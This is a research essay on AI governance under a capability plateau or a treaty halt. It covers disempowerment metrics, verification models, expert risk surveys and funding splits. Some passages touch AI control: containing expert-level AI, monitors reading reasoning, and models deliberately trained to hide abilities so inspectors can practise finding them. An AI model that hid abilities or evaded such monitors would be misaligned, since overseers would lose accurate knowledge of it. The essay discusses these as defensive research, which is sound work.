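Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, major corporate decisions, and popular content, as well as its role in writing and applying laws. These indicators help spot trends, but they measure AI's activity more than people's influence. For example, a mayor who uses AI to draft every letter may still be fully in charge.

Testing whether people can still change the outcome would be more informative. A tax office could work without its AI for one day every few months and record how many cases its staff finished and how many they got wrong. If the same drill caused twice the backlog five years later, the office would have become more dependent on its AI. Political scientists already compare opinion surveys with the policies governments adopt. They could check whether the match gets worse in agencies that rely heavily on AI,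 although agencies that adopt AI early may differ in other ways.

Another approach is to give everyone an AI representative that serves their interests. Ryan Greenblatt, in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, argues that good representatives would solve most of the problem if people got them early enough. They could invest people's savings, notice when shareholders had lost control of a company, and warn people who were about to do something they would themselves consider a mistake. To stop a few developers from controlling all these representatives, he would require companies to let outside firms retrain their models for users, with safeguards against uses such as bioweapons. He doubts the value of a more popular idea, making people who work with AI more productive so that they stay employable, because companies already have a huge incentive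 to do that.

Commenters on his post reply that representatives would be least useful when people most needed them. While AI is still limited, a large company gets more out of it than an ordinary person does, because the company has better lawyers and more time. Once AI is good enough that skill no longer matters, most people may have nothing left to bargain with. A plateau would prolong the period when the company has the advantage, but it would also give ordinary people years to use the votes and jobs they still had.

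Kulveit (2025) argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that AI representatives for individuals would help only marginally, because states and corporations pursue their own goals and would have AI too. If a tenant has one AI lawyer and the landlord's company has 10,000, the tenant may lose even if their lawyer is perfectly loyal. The tenant also needs courts and tenancy laws that don't reward whoever files the most paperwork.

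Researchers can already test whether an assistant is loyal to its user. They could give it the same consumer complaint twice, once against an unrelated company and once against the assistant's own developer, and see whether its advice is weaker in the second case. They could also check whether it will tell a user something unwelcome after the user has praised it for agreeing. Sharma and colleagues' findings suggest that such tests should also measure whether people are glad of the advice a month later, because immediate ratings can favour bad advice.

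Institutions could be designed to make it easier to undo a decision to hand work to AI. A legislature could let an agency automate decisions for three years, with the permission expiring unless the legislature voted to renew it. Hospitals and courts could keep enough trained people to run essential services without AI. Keeping these staff costs money every year and looks wasteful until something goes wrong, so competitive pressure will tend to lead to cuts. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss limits on AI's autonomy and higher taxes on the revenue it generates, but a country that adopts them alone may lose business to one that doesn't.

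AI might also improve democratic decisions. If 10,000 residents comment on a plan for a new road, a person who spends three minutes on each comment needs 500 hours to read them all. AI could group and summarise the comments within minutes, then draft compromises for residents to vote on. But whoever controls the summary can steer the result, for instance by leaving out an awkward objection. To detect this, researchers could ask a random sample of the residents who commented whether the summary included their view, and have a model from another developer summarise the same comments for comparison.

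### Whether research can solve problems like these

Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, doubts that research will solve in time the problems that would remain even if developers solved alignment, including gradual disempowerment, misuse and the welfare of AI systems. He argues that researchers can't tell how much progress they are making on these problems, and that similar problems in philosophy have seen little progress in 300 years. Solving one also isn't enough if any of the others could be catastrophic. With five independent problems, the chance of solving all of them is about 3% if each has a 50% chance of being solved, and about 33% if each has an 80% chance.

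Dickens prefers a pause in AI development to the other approaches he considers, though he isn't sure a pause is achievable or would help. A commenter who researches one of these problems replies that they also want a pause but have no idea how to bring one about, while they can at least find ways to reduce inequality and the concentration of power.

Dickens's argument applies if transformative AI arrives within ten years, and a long plateau would remove that deadline. A plateau could also resemble another approach he discusses: building human-level AI, stopping there, and using it to work on the remaining problems. It would halt progress without a treaty, though perhaps below human level. The available AI might not help much, since Dickens expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at AI research, and METR's November tests found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

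Gradual disempowerment is also a more practical problem than Dickens's comparison with philosophy suggests. Researchers can test whether a tax office can work without its AI, or whether an assistant gives biased advice about its developer, without settling what a good society is. Getting people to act on the answers is harder. Dickens notes that nearly all moral philosophers agree that factory farming is wrong, yet it continues. Research on institutions is more likely to matter if a particular agency or legislature has asked for it and has the power to use it.

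Extra time also helps less with this problem than with misalignment. If AI capability stands still, a model's hidden aims don't become harder to find while researchers spend ten years looking. But over those ten years, people would keep handing work to AI, and experienced staff would retire. Davidson suggests waiting to address gradual disempowerment until it becomes visible, when people will understand it better. That is reasonable for expensive remedies, such as a reserve of human staff in every public service. Waiting doesn't work for measurement, because nobody in 2036 will be able to test how well caseworkers made decisions on their own in 2026.

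## What to work on if the ceiling is set by agreement

Under an agreed ceiling, unlike in a technical plateau, at least one government or company could build a much stronger AI system but has promised not to. The others need ways to check that it keeps its promise. The parties also intend to lift the ceiling one day, and the halt exists largely to give people time to finish research on aligning superintelligence, which could go unused for decades in a technical plateau.

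### Two designs for a halt

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It is a scenario of what the group thinks should happen, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and AI keeps improving under a ceiling that the two countries raise together. In 2035 they stop raising it at the level of top human experts and hold it there until 2040. The AI Futures Project says superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

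Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, explained its four principles in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026): countries slow AI research down, make it public, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep the deal reversible. If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the data centres built since it began, so that a new race would start with no more computing power than the old one. The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does happen.

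The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, would stop much earlier. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is meant to halt AI before it can automate AI research. The treaty would ban any new training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so developers could not legally repeat even that run. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. People could keep using today's safe applications, and developers could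 still build specialised AI such as self-driving software.

The draft is a year old, and part of it may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues warned that once someone has trained a model that can do much of AI research, governments would have to control how people use it as well as which models they train. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, which suggests that such a model is close.

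### Who does the research

In Plan A, AI does most of the alignment research during the halt. Developers don't assume that their expert-level AI is aligned, so they contain it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes how in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Developers keep the AI in guarded data centres whose connections are so slow that copying the model out would take decades. AI from other companies and countries watches its behaviour, and monitors read its written reasoning. Researchers also build misaligned models on purpose to see how they behave.

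This AI's first job is to help make AI researchers trustworthy enough not to fake their results. Huge numbers of copies then work on aligning superintelligence. In the best case, they replace current designs with a more mathematical kind of AI that people can prove things about. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone, but he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers working at 100 times human speed would need only a few years. If the work took longer, Plan A would let the pause continue.

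Scher and colleagues don't want to rely on AI systems to do alignment research. Early systems may be unable to solve alignment or may not be under control, and more capable ones would be more dangerous. People would therefore have to do most of the work, potentially for decades. World leaders might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success going back years and agreed on which methods work for superintelligence. The conditions could also include strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project.

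The design of the agreement therefore affects which research to fund now. Plan A needs methods for containing and monitoring AI more capable than today's. Under MIRI's treaty, researchers could not train large new models, so they would depend more on theory and studying existing models. If Kokotajlo is right about human researchers, MIRI's halt would also have to last well over a decade. A halt gets harder to verify every year.

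### Why verification gets harder

Verification looks feasible at first because the best AI needs thousands of specialised chips. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach takeoff with them.

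But better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a cheat has to hide. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train now would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and MIRI's treaty requires no approval for runs below that size. If each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the 16 chips that anyone may own would need about five years for the 10^24 run but only 18 days for the 10^22 run. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated more recently, this hundredfold drop would take about two and a half years.

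This is the main reason the treaty bans research on algorithms. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers.

Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, but it makes AI research public. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that somebody might publish a method efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware, and wants governments to restrict publication. Another commenter replies that if only the American and Chinese governments knew such a method, each could use it without the other finding out. Secrecy would therefore help against small groups, but it would not help against those two governments, which are the parties most able to break the deal.

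### How long an agreement might hold

More computing power also shortens the time a country has to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the model, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Fewer ideas spread as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

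In the model, both countries stop improving AI but keep building data centres, and computing power doubles every six months. The longer the follower waits before cheating, the more chips it has. It would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two.

Gan then assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it catches up undetected, but only 1.0 if the other country finds out in time and restarts. If p is the chance of timely detection, cheating doesn't pay as long as

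1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) ≤ 2.5,

which means p has to be at least 32%. Inspectors discover cheating at random, at an average rate of m discoveries a month, so their chance of success within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32%, m has to be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Since compliance is worth only 1.5 more than racing, neither country will pay for an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. The agreement therefore works only while catching up takes at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months, and in this example that condition fails after month 18.9.

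| Change to Gan's example, with a planned pause of 36 months | Last month in which both countries would comply |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Responding to a violation takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
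| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Gan warns that these numbers describe a scenario and do not estimate how long a treaty would last. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan had no evidence for choosing the payoffs. The model also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in this example the leader would still reach top-expert level first.

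The 18.9-month date therefore means little by itself. The direction of the effect is more believable, because a country with more chips will generally need less time to catch up. Plan A's pause would last 60 months, so it would need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or slower growth in computing power. A credible threat to destroy new data centres might also help. Even a country that expects to lose by cheating might cheat, and if its chance of detection were 32%, it would succeed 68% of the time.

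How much a halt achieves also depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, imagines a regulator who promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay development by no more than 12 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so it must finish within 30. To meet the cap, safety research has to halve the final model's risk 5.8 times, which takes at least 17.2 months even with all the computing power. If safety research were half as productive, this would take more than 34 months, and the regulator could not keep both promises.

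One policy in the model first puts all computing power into safety research. Development then follows its full-speed course, but it needs a smaller share of computing power because the total has grown, and the rest goes to more safety research. At the lowest productivity that allows both promises to be kept, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% is another judgement by the AI Futures Project, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes.

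### Where things stand

No law or treaty yet sets a ceiling on AI capability. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

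Companies have since begun to propose their own limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) suggests basing common limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A lower score generally means a more capable model. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they had reached a specific safety milestone, such as a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

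A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers this to limits on computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. But companies' scores aren't comparable, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split each word into more of them. If two equally good models each have a total prediction error of 690 on the same passage, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens scores 0.69 per token and the one that splits it into 1,300 scores 0.53. Measuring error per character would fix this. A harder problem is that the proposed score describes a model before reinforcement learning, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make the model more capable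 afterwards.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He calls six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay.

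Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) simulates these waits with the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delays are this short because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

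Restraint by one company also does little to slow its competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies and finds that when one slows down, the others slow only part of the way. In the model, the companies take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to top-expert AI when all of them race, and 69 months under a rule that binds them all.

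Some US politicians want to go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress. Neither ban is law. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the US paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

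### Objections to a halt

The halt may break down. Astral Codex Ten points to arms control, where New START expired in 2026 and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Kokotajlo warns that a new race could start with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power, which would leave less time to react than if there had been no deal. He proposes making the build-up reversible, while Astral Codex Ten proposes finishing the work within a decade or two. Safety research would still be useful after a collapse if the racing companies could apply it quickly, which is a good reason to do the most widely usable research early in a halt.

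A halt may also entrench the people in charge. MIRI's treaty would put the US and China on its executive council, concentrate chips in monitored sites and track researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, and propose narrow legal authority, transparency and international controls. They think the alternative is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. That argument depends on superintelligence coming. If AI were about to hit a technical plateau, the treaty would impose surveillance while preventing very little. Plan A would spread expert-level AI among many companies and countries, although people could still lose influence gradually as they handed over more work to AI.

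The third objection is that people would lose the benefits of better AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He wants to slow AI down but considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal.

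How much of AI's benefit people would forgo depends heavily on the agreement's design. Kokotajlo expects that even AI frozen at today's level would change society as much as the internet did, over about 20 years, and Plan A allows much more capable AI than that. People would forgo more under MIRI's treaty, and Scher and colleagues accept that loss because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. Alexander says a very long halt would leave people exposed to dangers that better AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so he thinks waiting decades is justified but waiting centuries is not.

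### Work that an agreed ceiling would need

These kinds of work would matter a great deal under an agreed ceiling, but much less under a technical plateau:

- Building devices that show whether chips are running existing models or training new ones, without exposing customers' data. Alexander thinks the technology is one to two years from ready, so work on it has to start before a deal.
- Finding hidden chips, and estimating each year what a secret project could achieve with them as algorithms improve.
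- Measuring capability in ways that developers can't manipulate. A developer close to the ceiling has a reason to make its model look weaker. Researchers could train models to hide an ability and see whether inspectors find it.
- Planning how to respond to a violation. In Gan's main example, a one-month delay in responding ends the agreement about four months earlier.
- Deciding which safety experiments a research ban should allow, since a better understanding of how models work could also help people build stronger ones.
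- Setting the evidence that would justify lifting the ceiling, which includes measuring how much risk safety research actually removes.
- Learning to align and oversee systems far more capable than people, so that the methods are ready when the halt ends or fails.

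## Ranking the problems for a plateau

Few funders can pay for serious work on all five problems that would remain in a plateau, so they have to decide which comes first. Five criteria matter most:

- Severity is how much harm the problem could do with AI at the plateau's level, leaving aside what stronger AI might do later.
- Irreversibility is how hard the harm would be to undo. A hospital can restore hacked records from a backup, but nobody can recall a model's parameters once they are public.
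- Tractability is how much research could reduce the harm.
- Neglect is how little companies, governments and insurers would spend on the work anyway.
- Cost of delay is how much less the same work would achieve if it started five years later.

Two expert surveys provide evidence on severity and tractability. Neither team asked about a plateau, so some of the answers need adjusting.

### Which risks 272 experts consider most severe

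*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons after each round and can revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming business as usual, with no new AI-specific safeguards, and then assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

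Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. These are their average estimates for some of the risks they rated highest:

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
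| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The definition of "catastrophe" covers more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage such as the worldwide collapse of democracy, so financial losses alone can meet it. According to MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. US agencies value a life saved at roughly $10 million, so by that standard a million deaths would be about a hundred times as bad as a $100 billion loss.

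The financial threshold is also not far above current losses. Saeri and colleagues raised it from $10 billion because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. An expert who added up losses over five years could count fraud costing just over $20 billion a year as a catastrophe.

The order of the top risks is uncertain. The five highest average severity scores are between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, and the 95% confidence interval for the probability of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15% to 27.5%. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. They specialise in AI risk but have no proven record as forecasters. People who volunteer for such a study may also be more worried than their colleagues. Because the risk categories overlap, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the probabilities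 into one figure.

Vasco Grilo, commenting on the announcement by Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, asks how much the estimates would change if they covered all causes of harm and not just AI. If they barely changed, experts might be blaming AI for dangers that would exist without it. A funder needs to know how much AI adds to the risk, which the study did not measure.

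The second set of estimates is only weak evidence of tractability. Experts did not assess particular measures, and risks with higher starting estimates had further to fall. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell proportionally by about 39% for power centralization, 43% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 47% for misalignment. These differences are too small to show that one problem is easier to reduce than another. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that some of the remaining risk comes from competition, market concentration and the replacement of human labour, which safeguards on models can't easily fix.

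### Which research 53 specialists consider most promising

O'Brien and colleagues surveyed researchers about research areas instead of risks. They ran the survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, between December 2024 and March 2025. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 of them rated the areas they knew, out of a list of 105, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Importance measured how strongly respondents agreed that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. Tractability measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score of up to 25. Seventy-six areas received enough ratings to rank.

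| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
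| 7 | Measuring and testing groups of agents | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of groups of agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 |
| 44 | Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| 54 | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 |

Six of the top ten areas involve better tests for dangerous abilities. Because the ranking multiplies each area's ratings, one low rating pulls down its rank. This is why access control ranks 44th, although respondents considered it as important as testing for deception.

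Some of the ranks are fragile. Only three people rated the importance of forecasting new abilities, and all gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, forecasting would have dropped from first place to sixth. Agent monitoring's rank is more reliable, because nine people rated it and they largely agreed. Respondents also chose which fields to rate, so specialists in multi-agent research may have rated their own field generously.

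O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and social research, so nobody rated work on gradual disempowerment, and its absence from the ranking doesn't mean it should come last.

### What a plateau would probably change

Experts' fear of dangerous capabilities would probably fall the most in a plateau. One participant in the Delphi study argued that these capabilities are hard to predict because they emerge from scaling, and that worry would fade if scaling stopped producing new ones. But a plateau now would still leave AI more capable than it was in autumn 2025. Another participant expected models to complete tasks of 40 to 80 hours reliably by 2030, and the best models already complete week-long tasks about half the time.

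The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks would probably fall much less, because existing abilities would keep spreading. Power centralization and unemployment don't require better models either. Competitive dynamics are harder to judge. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the study's leaders, calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". In a plateau, companies would have less reason to rush out the next model, but they might cut safety spending to compete on price.

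A five-year horizon also leaves out much of the harm from slow problems. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, but only 20th for severity by 2030. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may miss some of what experts care about, and that experts using it may find sudden security disasters easier to imagine than gradual social change. If experts rated severity over twenty years instead, their ratings for overreliance and loss of human agency would probably be higher.

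Forecasting new AI abilities would lose much of its value in a plateau, although groups of agents could still develop new ones. If its importance fell from 5 to 3, this research area would drop from first place to 48th. One respondent worried that this research could help developers make AI more capable, so it might help end the plateau.

Research that takes a long time would rank higher in a plateau. Security work such as access control scored poorly partly because the survey allowed only two years and $10 million. If a longer programme raised the tractability of access control from 2.75 to 4, its promise score would rise to 19 and it would move from 44th place to sixth. Tests for dangerous abilities would stay important, and their results would stay valid for longer. The rating for formal verification is probably too low even without a plateau, because AI has become much better at writing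 proofs since March 2025.

### A scored example

The scores below are judgements, not measurements, and illustrate a method. They run from 1 to 5, and a higher score means a stronger reason for a charitable or public funder to pay for research now. In the first case, AI capability stays at today's level for five years.

| Problem | Severity | Irreversibility | Tractability | Neglect | Cost of delay | Total |
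| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Misalignment | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| Multi-agent failure | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Unreliability | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

The second case is a twenty-year stall slightly above today's level.

| Problem | Severity | Irreversibility | Tractability | Neglect | Cost of delay | Total |
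| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual disempowerment | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 19 |
| Misuse | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| Misalignment | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| Multi-agent failure | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 16 |
| Unreliability | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

**Severity.** Misuse scores 5 in both cases because a biological attack could kill more than a million people, though the evidence that today's AI would help with one is weak. Misaligned agents could badly damage computer networks, and failures among agents could crash a market, so both score 3. Both scores rise to 4 in the long stall, when people will have given agents control of more systems. Unreliability mostly causes small losses, which add up as use grows. Disempowerment would not go far in five years because institutions would still need most of their staff. Twenty years of slightly better AI could remove people from much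 of office and government work, but probably not from the whole economy.

**Irreversibility.** People can repair most of the damage from misuse and misalignment, but they can't bring back the dead or recall an escaped model. Most of an unreliable system's mistakes are correctable. Multi-agent failure starts at 2 because an exchange can cancel trades after a crash caused by agents, but it rises to 3 because essential services may eventually depend on networks of agents. One expert in the Delphi study feared that people would be unable to "just turn it off". An office that automated its work five years ago can rehire experienced staff, but after twenty years it would have to train new staff with few people left to teach them.

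**Tractability.** Researchers have reduced many measurable kinds of misalignment, and twenty years with similar models would help them find hidden ones. They can test unreliability and multi-agent failures in simulations, and the specialists' ratings for multi-agent research support a score of about 4. Some defences against misuse, such as new vaccines and replacement equipment, may take longer than five years, so misuse scores higher in the long stall. Disempowerment scores 2 because getting institutions to act on it is much harder than measuring it.

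**Neglect.** Customers pay for reliability, and would pay for more of it once they could no longer wait for a better model. Governments and software companies already spend heavily on security, though schools and small hospitals remain exposed. AI developers pay to fix misalignment that embarrasses them but have less reason to look for hidden aims. They still rarely test agents in groups, though accidents over twenty years would probably bring in regulators. Hardly any company loses money when people lose influence, so disempowerment scores 5. The score falls to 4 in the long stall because unions and political parties would eventually notice the problem.

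**Harm from delay.** Restricting access to dangerous abilities only works until open-weight models catch up, so misuse scores 5 in the short stall. In the long stall, defences that arrive late would still be useful for years. Misalignment scores 4 in the short stall because stronger AI would follow in year six, but only 2 in the long stall, when researchers have twenty years. Agents need common standards before companies build incompatible systems, though a long stall would leave time to replace bad ones. Engineers can improve reliability at almost any point. Disempowerment scores 3 in the short stall because researchers have to measure people's unaided skills while they still have them. It scores 5 in the long stall because every year of dependence would also make automation harder to undo.

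Misuse leads the five-year case by one point. Raising misalignment's severity score from 3 to 5 would put it first, 19 to 18. A funder who counts the harm that stronger AI could do after the stall should make that change. Lowering misuse's severity score from 5 to 3 would also put misalignment first, and would be reasonable if trials showed that AI gives novices no real help with biological weapons.

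In the twenty-year case, lowering disempowerment's severity score from 4 to 2 would cut its total to 17 and put misuse first. Good evidence that AI still makes human work more valuable after years of reorganisation would justify that change. A government that expects to pay for all the work itself could ignore the neglect score, which would also put misuse first.

Multiplying the scores, as O'Brien and colleagues do, gives the same order in both cases. But the scores are rough judgements, and a one-point lead is too small to base a budget on. Unreliability's low rank is more robust, since no change to a single score would put it first in either case.

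Some projects help with several problems at once. Better monitoring of agents, for example, can expose misalignment, ordinary errors and failures that spread between agents, so it may be worth funding before a project that addresses only the top-ranked problem.

### Four rival rankings

One argument for ranking misuse first is that it needs no further progress in AI, only cheaper access to existing abilities. Weapons and cyberattacks were also the concern that the most Delphi experts (26.8%) placed in their top three. The main objection is that severity alone doesn't show where extra research money would help. Banks and armies already have large security budgets, and many of the remaining weaknesses are old computers and staff shortages, which require money for equipment and hiring more than research.

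The case for reliability depends on the good that AI could do, which the tables leave out. If a diagnostic system is accurate on average but fails unpredictably, hospitals may refuse to use it, and no incident database will record the patients it could have saved. Unreliable AI could also cause enough public anger to get useful systems banned along with dangerous ones. Putting reliability first makes most sense for an AI company or a health service, which would benefit directly. A charity has less reason to, because companies would pay for much of the work anyway.

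People who rank disempowerment first care most about what happens if nobody acts, because dependence on AI grows over time. One expert in a Delphi study named overreliance as a top concern because it "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". But partial automation might strengthen many workers' position, and researchers have few proven ways to change how institutions behave.

Misalignment comes first for people who doubt that the plateau will last. Even a plateau with only a 10% chance of ending each year has about a 65% chance of ending within ten years. Stronger AI could then arrive quickly, and a failure to align it might be permanent. A technical plateau might end because of a new kind of AI, and methods developed on today's models may not work on it. Under this ranking, research that would carry over to different designs is therefore worth more than fixes for the faults of current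 models. Much of that research's value depends on a later takeoff, so a funder should judge it partly by how likely a takeoff is.

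## Dividing a portfolio between plateau and takeoff

A funder who has ranked the problems of a plateau still has to decide how much to spend on them rather than on preparing for a takeoff. The answer depends on how likely each scenario is, how much the money would achieve in it, how quickly the good projects run out, and how much of the work could wait until people know which scenario they are in.

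### A simple model

Each scenario has a probability, p, and a leverage, L, which is how much a given effort improves the outcome if that scenario comes true. If x is the amount spent on preparing for a scenario, the funder should choose the amounts that maximise the sum, over all scenarios, of

p × L × f(x).

The function f describes diminishing returns. The first million dollars pay for the best projects, and later millions pay for worse ones.

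At the best split, one more dollar has the same expected benefit in every scenario, because otherwise the funder could gain by moving money between scenarios. If f is a logarithm, each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, and one more dollar adds p × L/x, so the best split gives each scenario money in proportion to p × L. If f is a square root, doubling the benefit takes four times the money. Returns then diminish more slowly than with a logarithm, so the funder has less reason to spread the money, and each scenario's share is proportional to the square of p × L.

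If the chance of a plateau is 20% and leverage is equal, the weights are 0.2 for plateau and 0.8 for takeoff. Logarithmic returns then give a 20/80 split. Square-root returns give a split proportional to the squared weights, 0.04 and 0.64, which is about 6/94. Takeoff here includes steady progress, because that also leads to much stronger AI, only later.

| Chance of a plateau | Leverage in a plateau, compared with takeoff | Plateau share, logarithmic | Plateau share, square root |
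| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | A third | 8% | 0.7% |
| 20% | Equal | 20% | 6% |
| 20% | Three times | 43% | 36% |
| 40% | A third | 18% | 5% |
| 40% | Equal | 40% | 31% |
| 40% | Three times | 67% | 80% |

Nobody knows how the returns to alignment research change with spending, but an imperfect split can lose little of the expected benefit. With square-root returns, a 20% chance of a plateau and equal leverage in both scenarios, the best share to spend on the plateau is about 6%. A funder who spends 20% on it instead loses about 2% of the expected benefit, and one who spends nothing on it loses 3%. With logarithmic returns, spending nothing on any possible scenario is infinitely bad, but only because the calculation leaves out what others spend on it. In practice the returns depend on everyone's spending, so a funder needs to know what others already fund.

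### What can wait

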